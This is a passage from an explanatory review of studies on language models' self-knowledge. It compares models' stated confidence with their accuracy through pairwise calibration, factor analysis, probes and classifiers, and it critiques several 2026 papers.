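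If two models each answer yes to half the questions, and both answer yes to a third of all the questions, the ordinary correlation between their answers is 0.33, but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5. The difference matters most when one model answers yes more often than the other. If one answers yes to 90% of questions and the other to 50%, their ordinary correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if they rank the questions identically.

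The researchers then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scales that could explain the correlations among all 20 models. For judgements made before the attempt, a single scale accounted for 55% of the variation in confidence on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual questions the models' confidence follows a shared scale of difficulty, and that the models differ mainly in where they switch from yes to no. The evidence is weaker for LegalBench, where the first scale accounted for 36% and a second for 31%.

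A model's threshold for answering yes also tends to carry over between subjects. Models that answered yes more often than others on one benchmark usually did so on the rest, with a median correlation of about 0.5. Confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 can behave the same way. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of how well six models judge authors' ages, the models' average confidence ranged from 62 to 88. Confidence was a far more reliable guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Three of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported higher confidence on wrong answers than on right ones.

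Models may also be alike in which subjects their confidence is informative on. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in six groups of subjects. Cacioli considers the ordering of these groups across the whole set of models reliable, but not a distinct profile for each model.

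### Comparing two models question by question

Models that know their own abilities could still agree about which questions are difficult, because models also tend to succeed on the same questions. Moran and Whiting therefore tested whether differences in confidence between two models match differences in their results. They call this match pairwise calibration. For each question, they subtract model B's judgement from model A's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. They then do the same with the models' results, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The four questions below are invented.

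| Question | A and B think they can answer | A and B are right | Confidence difference | Performance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, no | Yes, no | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes, no | Yes, yes | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | No, yes | No, yes | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | 0 | 0 |

Kendall's tau-b measures whether the two columns of differences put the questions in the same order:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

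N is the number of pairs of questions, C is the number of pairs with the same order in both columns, and D is the number with opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second columns. Four questions make six pairs. Questions 1 and 2 tie on confidence, questions 2 and 4 tie on performance, and the other four pairs have the same order in both columns, so tau-b is 4 / √(5 × 5), or 0.8. A value of 1 would mean perfect pairwise calibration, and 0 would mean no relation.

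Tau-b averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MathBench. Moran and Whiting compared these averages with two kinds of shuffled data. The first shuffle reorders all four lists separately (A's confidence, B's confidence, A's results and B's results). This keeps each model's accuracy and rate of yes answers but removes any other connection between the lists, so tau-b averages about 0. The observed averages were slightly higher, and more pairs of models had significant results than chance would produce.

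The second shuffle keeps each model's confidence paired with its own results but reorders the questions separately for A and B. A's confidence still predicts A's success as well as before, but it no longer predicts B's. The real averages were significantly below the values from this shuffle, except on MathBench. Moran and Whiting infer that almost all the calibration is shared between models.

That inference needs care, because this gap can appear even when each model judges only itself. Suppose two models are each right on half the questions and have the same result on 80% of them. Each predicts its own result with 75% accuracy, and their prediction errors are independent. Their pairwise calibration is 0.32, and the second shuffle raises it to 0.46. The real value of 0.32 is lower because the models often succeed together, so each model's prediction about itself is also informative about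 the other. Still, this moderate self-knowledge would produce a value more than eight times SQuAD's 0.037.

Some of the small remaining signal comes from differences in overall ability. For example, given 10 easy, 10 medium and 10 hard questions, a strong model might solve the easy and medium ones while a weak model solves only the easy ones. If each model answers yes to exactly the questions it solves, their pairwise calibration is a perfect 1. To do this, each model needs only the shared scale of difficulty and a rough idea of its own level, not knowledge of any particular strength.

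Moran and Whiting therefore restricted the comparison to models with similar accuracy. Average pairwise calibration then fell to about zero on every benchmark except MathBench. This left fewer pairs, which makes a small effect harder to detect, but the average itself shrank, not only its statistical significance.

### Where confidence and performance part

Shared confidence might at least follow how hard the questions are. To test this, Moran and Whiting gave each question a score on the main confidence scale and another on the main performance scale, which they derived from the models' results. They repeated the comparison on contested questions, for which 10% to 90% of models answered yes and 10% to 90% were right. The table gives the correlations between the two scores.

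| Benchmark | Before the attempt: all questions | Before: contested | After the attempt: all questions | After: contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.591 | 0.230 | 0.290 | 0.032 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.376 | 0.189 | −0.312 | −0.148 |
| LegalBench | 0.038 | −0.028 | – | – |
| MathBench | 0.209 | 0.000 | 0.360 | 0.344 |
| OmniMath | 0.431 | 0.075 | 0.495 | 0.140 |
| SciCode | 0.277 | 0.149 | 0.085 | 0.056 |

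On SQuAD, much of the agreement came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. (The paper reports 1,015 contested SQuAD questions but a total sample of only 1,000, so at least one figure is wrong.) Moran and Whiting suggest that on contested questions the models respond to surface features such as length and vocabulary. The LegalBench figure of 0.038 fits this, since models there agreed somewhat about which questions looked hard, but those judgments had almost no relation to which questions the models tended to get wrong.

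Part of the drop from 0.591 to 0.230 was inevitable, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both scores, which lowers almost any correlation. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball less well among professional players than among people in general. The drop does show that shared confidence helps little on contested questions, but it doesn't by itself show that models judge these questions differently.

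### Solving the problem when asked only for confidence

MathBench seemed to be the exception. Its pairwise calibration stayed at about the same level when the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy. When they then separated models trained to reason at length from ordinary models, the signal came mostly from pairs with one model of each kind, which had a median tau-b of 0.129. It wasn't significant among pairs of reasoning models or pairs of ordinary ones.

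The explanations that accompanied the yes/no answers suggested that the reasoning models often solved the problem first and then reported on the result, although the prompt had asked only whether they could solve it. To count these cases, Moran and Whiting searched each explanation for five signs of a solution attempt: phrases such as "therefore", mathematical notation, words such as "substitute", numbered steps and a length above 120 words. An explanation with three signs counted as an attempt. They had no labelled examples to test this rule on, but they checked a sample by hand and describe the difference between the two groups of models as not subtle.

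A judgement made this way can still be useful. Podolak and Verma found that reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate. Yoon and colleagues also found this, and count it as a strength of reasoning models. But the model has to do the task to make the judgement, which takes about as much computation as answering.

The explanation leaves unclear why pairs of reasoning models showed no significant signal, since one might expect their confidence to differ when both attempt a problem and only one succeeds. A failed attempt may often look finished to the model that wrote it, so both models answer yes. Or the reasoning models may have seldom differed in their results, leaving few questions on which to detect a signal.

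### A model's own votes against outside predictions

A single yes or no might hide uncertainty that repeated questioning would reveal. For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting therefore asked at least one typical model for its judgement 20 times at a temperature of 1 and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this with the average of all 20 models' single judgements and with a simple classifier that used 40 features of the question and the model's explanation, such as length and the number of hedging words. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the model was right.

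| Benchmark and model | Model's own yes-rate | Consensus of all models | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
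| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The consensus matched or beat the model's own judgement in every row. The best case for self-report is GPT-4o on SQuAD, where the model's yes-rate beat the classifier by 0.048 but was still slightly behind the consensus. No other version of the classifier scored above 0.691, even with access to the text of the answer.

These comparisons don't rule out self-knowledge. Averaging 20 models' judgements cancels much of the noise in each one, so the consensus could predict better than a model's own judgement even if every model had some private information. The students that Nelson and colleagues tested in 1986 also had some information specific to themselves, yet an outside measure predicted their results better. A sharper test would be whether adding a model's own yes-rate improves a prediction that already includes the consensus.

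The classifier had an advantage too, because it learned from answers marked right or wrong. On LegalBench, it reached 0.662 from the question text alone. That benchmark has 38 types of question about contract clauses, so the classifier could have learned which types Gemini usually got wrong. Its score shows that the question text helps predict whether Gemini will answer correctly, but not that Gemini had information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence failed to reflect.

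### Limits of the yes/no study

Yes/no answers don't show how confident a model is, since models that are 60% and 95% sure both answer yes. At a temperature of 0, a model that would otherwise answer yes 51% of the time also gives the same answer as one that would always say yes. This makes pairwise calibration less sensitive. Only the analysis with 20 repeated judgements avoided the problem, and it used one model at a time.

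Altering the benchmarks may also have exaggerated how much the models have in common. Some questions, such as one that begins "Which of the following", become ambiguous without their passage or options, and every model is likely to fail on these, whatever its strengths. Moran and Whiting acknowledge this risk. It matters less for the comparison of models with similar accuracy, which used only questions that some models got right and others got wrong.

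The factor analysis is the weakest part. It assumes that hidden confidence follows a bell curve, which the researchers didn't test and consider almost certainly wrong. On MathBench, OmniMath and SciCode, it also produced sets of correlations that can't all be true at once. For example, if model A's confidence has a correlation of 0.9 with both B's and C's, the correlation between B's and C's must be at least 0.62. The estimated scales on those three benchmarks therefore mean little. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the factor analysis, because pairwise calibration uses the yes/no answers directly.

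The title overstates the results, which do show a small signal above chance. A fairer reading is that yes/no judgements by these 20 models revealed almost nothing about each model's particular strengths on individual questions.

### Numerical predictions

In two newer studies, models rated their confidence with numbers instead of yes or no, and there was again little sign that it reflected their own ability. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, had ten open models estimate their chance of answering multiple-choice questions correctly, before trying them and without reasoning. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual chance of picking the right option.

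The team then adjusted each model's weights and added a probe to predict its accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73 on topics left out of training. For most models on general and medical questions, however, the prediction correlated more strongly with how concentrated the model's answers were than with how often they were right. If a model puts a probability of 0.97 on one wrong option out of four and 0.01 on each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency score, which measures concentration, is 0.88. One trained Qwen model gave high accuracy estimates on many such questions. Its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

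Consistency is a property of one model's answers, so such a prediction might be partly specific to that model. But different models can also be consistent on the same easy questions, and a correlation of 0.73 isn't enough to tell how much of the prediction is specific to the model and how much reflects the ease of the question. The method also turns the model into a classifier that can no longer answer questions, so it doesn't measure the confidence the model would state.

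Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, distinguished a model's knowledge of its own abilities from difficulty shared across models. They asked 26 open and six proprietary models that take images as well as text to predict their accuracy on each of 11 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading charts. Comparing two kinds of task by an open model's own predictions identified the harder one in 52% of cases, barely better than chance. Comparing them by the other models' average accuracy identified it in 94%.

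Kim and Moon then removed whatever the other models' average could explain from both the predictions and the actual accuracies. The correlation between the remainders shows whether a model expects to do unusually well on the tasks where it does. It averaged 0.12 for the open models, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28. This is compatible with no self-knowledge or a modest amount, and it concerns kinds of task rather than single questions.

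A model can predict its average score accurately and still misjudge how well it will do on particular tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and scored 87%. But its lowest prediction was for finding details in high-resolution images, where it was right 94% of the time.

Kim and Moon found a better signal by having each model answer five ungraded questions of every kind and averaging the probabilities it assigned to its own answers. The correlation with the model's particular strengths rose to 0.26 and was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. Using another model's probabilities on the same questions gave a correlation of −0.01. Confidence stated right after each answer gave only 0.13, so the models' token probabilities contained information about their particular weaknesses that their stated confidence hardly reflected.

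After training on their own past accuracy, three models could predict their overall accuracy on new kinds of task, but still not which kinds were hard for them. One of them, GLM-4.6V-Flash, did get better at predicting its particular strengths, and its correlation rose from about 0 to 0.36. The correlation reached 0.40 when it trained on a different model's accuracy instead, so learning about itself can't explain the gain.

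### Studies that find some self-knowledge

Other studies control for difficulty and report that confidence still predicts correctness. But such a link may come from the question alone, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They re-examined a test in which models had predicted labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text did at least as well as the models. The strength of each study's evidence therefore depends on how well it controls for difficulty.

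*Confidence Comes from Experience*, which used four models and nine benchmarks, has one of the stronger results. It measured a question's difficulty for one model by how many of the other three had solved it. Among questions of equal difficulty, stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.74, far higher than Moran and Whiting's results would suggest.

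Two differences may explain much of the contrast. First, three other models give only a rough measure of difficulty. If half of all models can solve a question, there is a one in eight chance that all three will solve it and make it look as if every model could, so each group still contains easier and harder questions. Second, the scores apply to attempts rather than questions, and a model that has worked through a task can detect signs that something went wrong. Moran and Whiting set out to exclude that kind of evidence.

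The same paper found that adding a model's record of past tasks raised the AUROC to 0.79, and that another model's record didn't supply the same information. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found, by contrast, that models predicting their own behaviour from measurements of it did no better with their own history than with another model's. An outside model given the same history predicted their behaviour better than they did (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19). A record can therefore contain information specific to one model even if that model is no better than others at using it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, but this concerns predicting their outputs, not knowing whether those outputs are correct.

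In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), graded confidence had an AUROC of about 0.87 and remained linked to correctness after the researchers adjusted for case difficulty. Leaving out information lowered confidence by about five points, as it should, but conflicting information had no significant effect. The adjustment seems to use the strength of the evidence in each case, not how other models did. The result is therefore good evidence that confidence can be useful in medical questions, but weak evidence that it is specific to a model.

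More generally, a model's confidence can be useful without reflecting self-knowledge. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how informative models' confidence was about correctness. Models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about (a rank correlation of 0.80). A model could get that benefit just by recognizing hard questions.

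Ackerman's evidence comes from models' decisions rather than their stated confidence. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's score by either answering a question or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. He tested whether models kept the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier run. He controlled for question features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own guess of how many educated people would know the answer.

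Many models kept such questions more often than these features could explain, though the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. When he replaced correctness with the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. These probabilities come from the model being tested, so this is some evidence that models act on a signal of their own. But he didn't control for how other models did on each question, so part of the effect could still come from difficulty that the models share and his features missed.

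The models also often relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at such questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.
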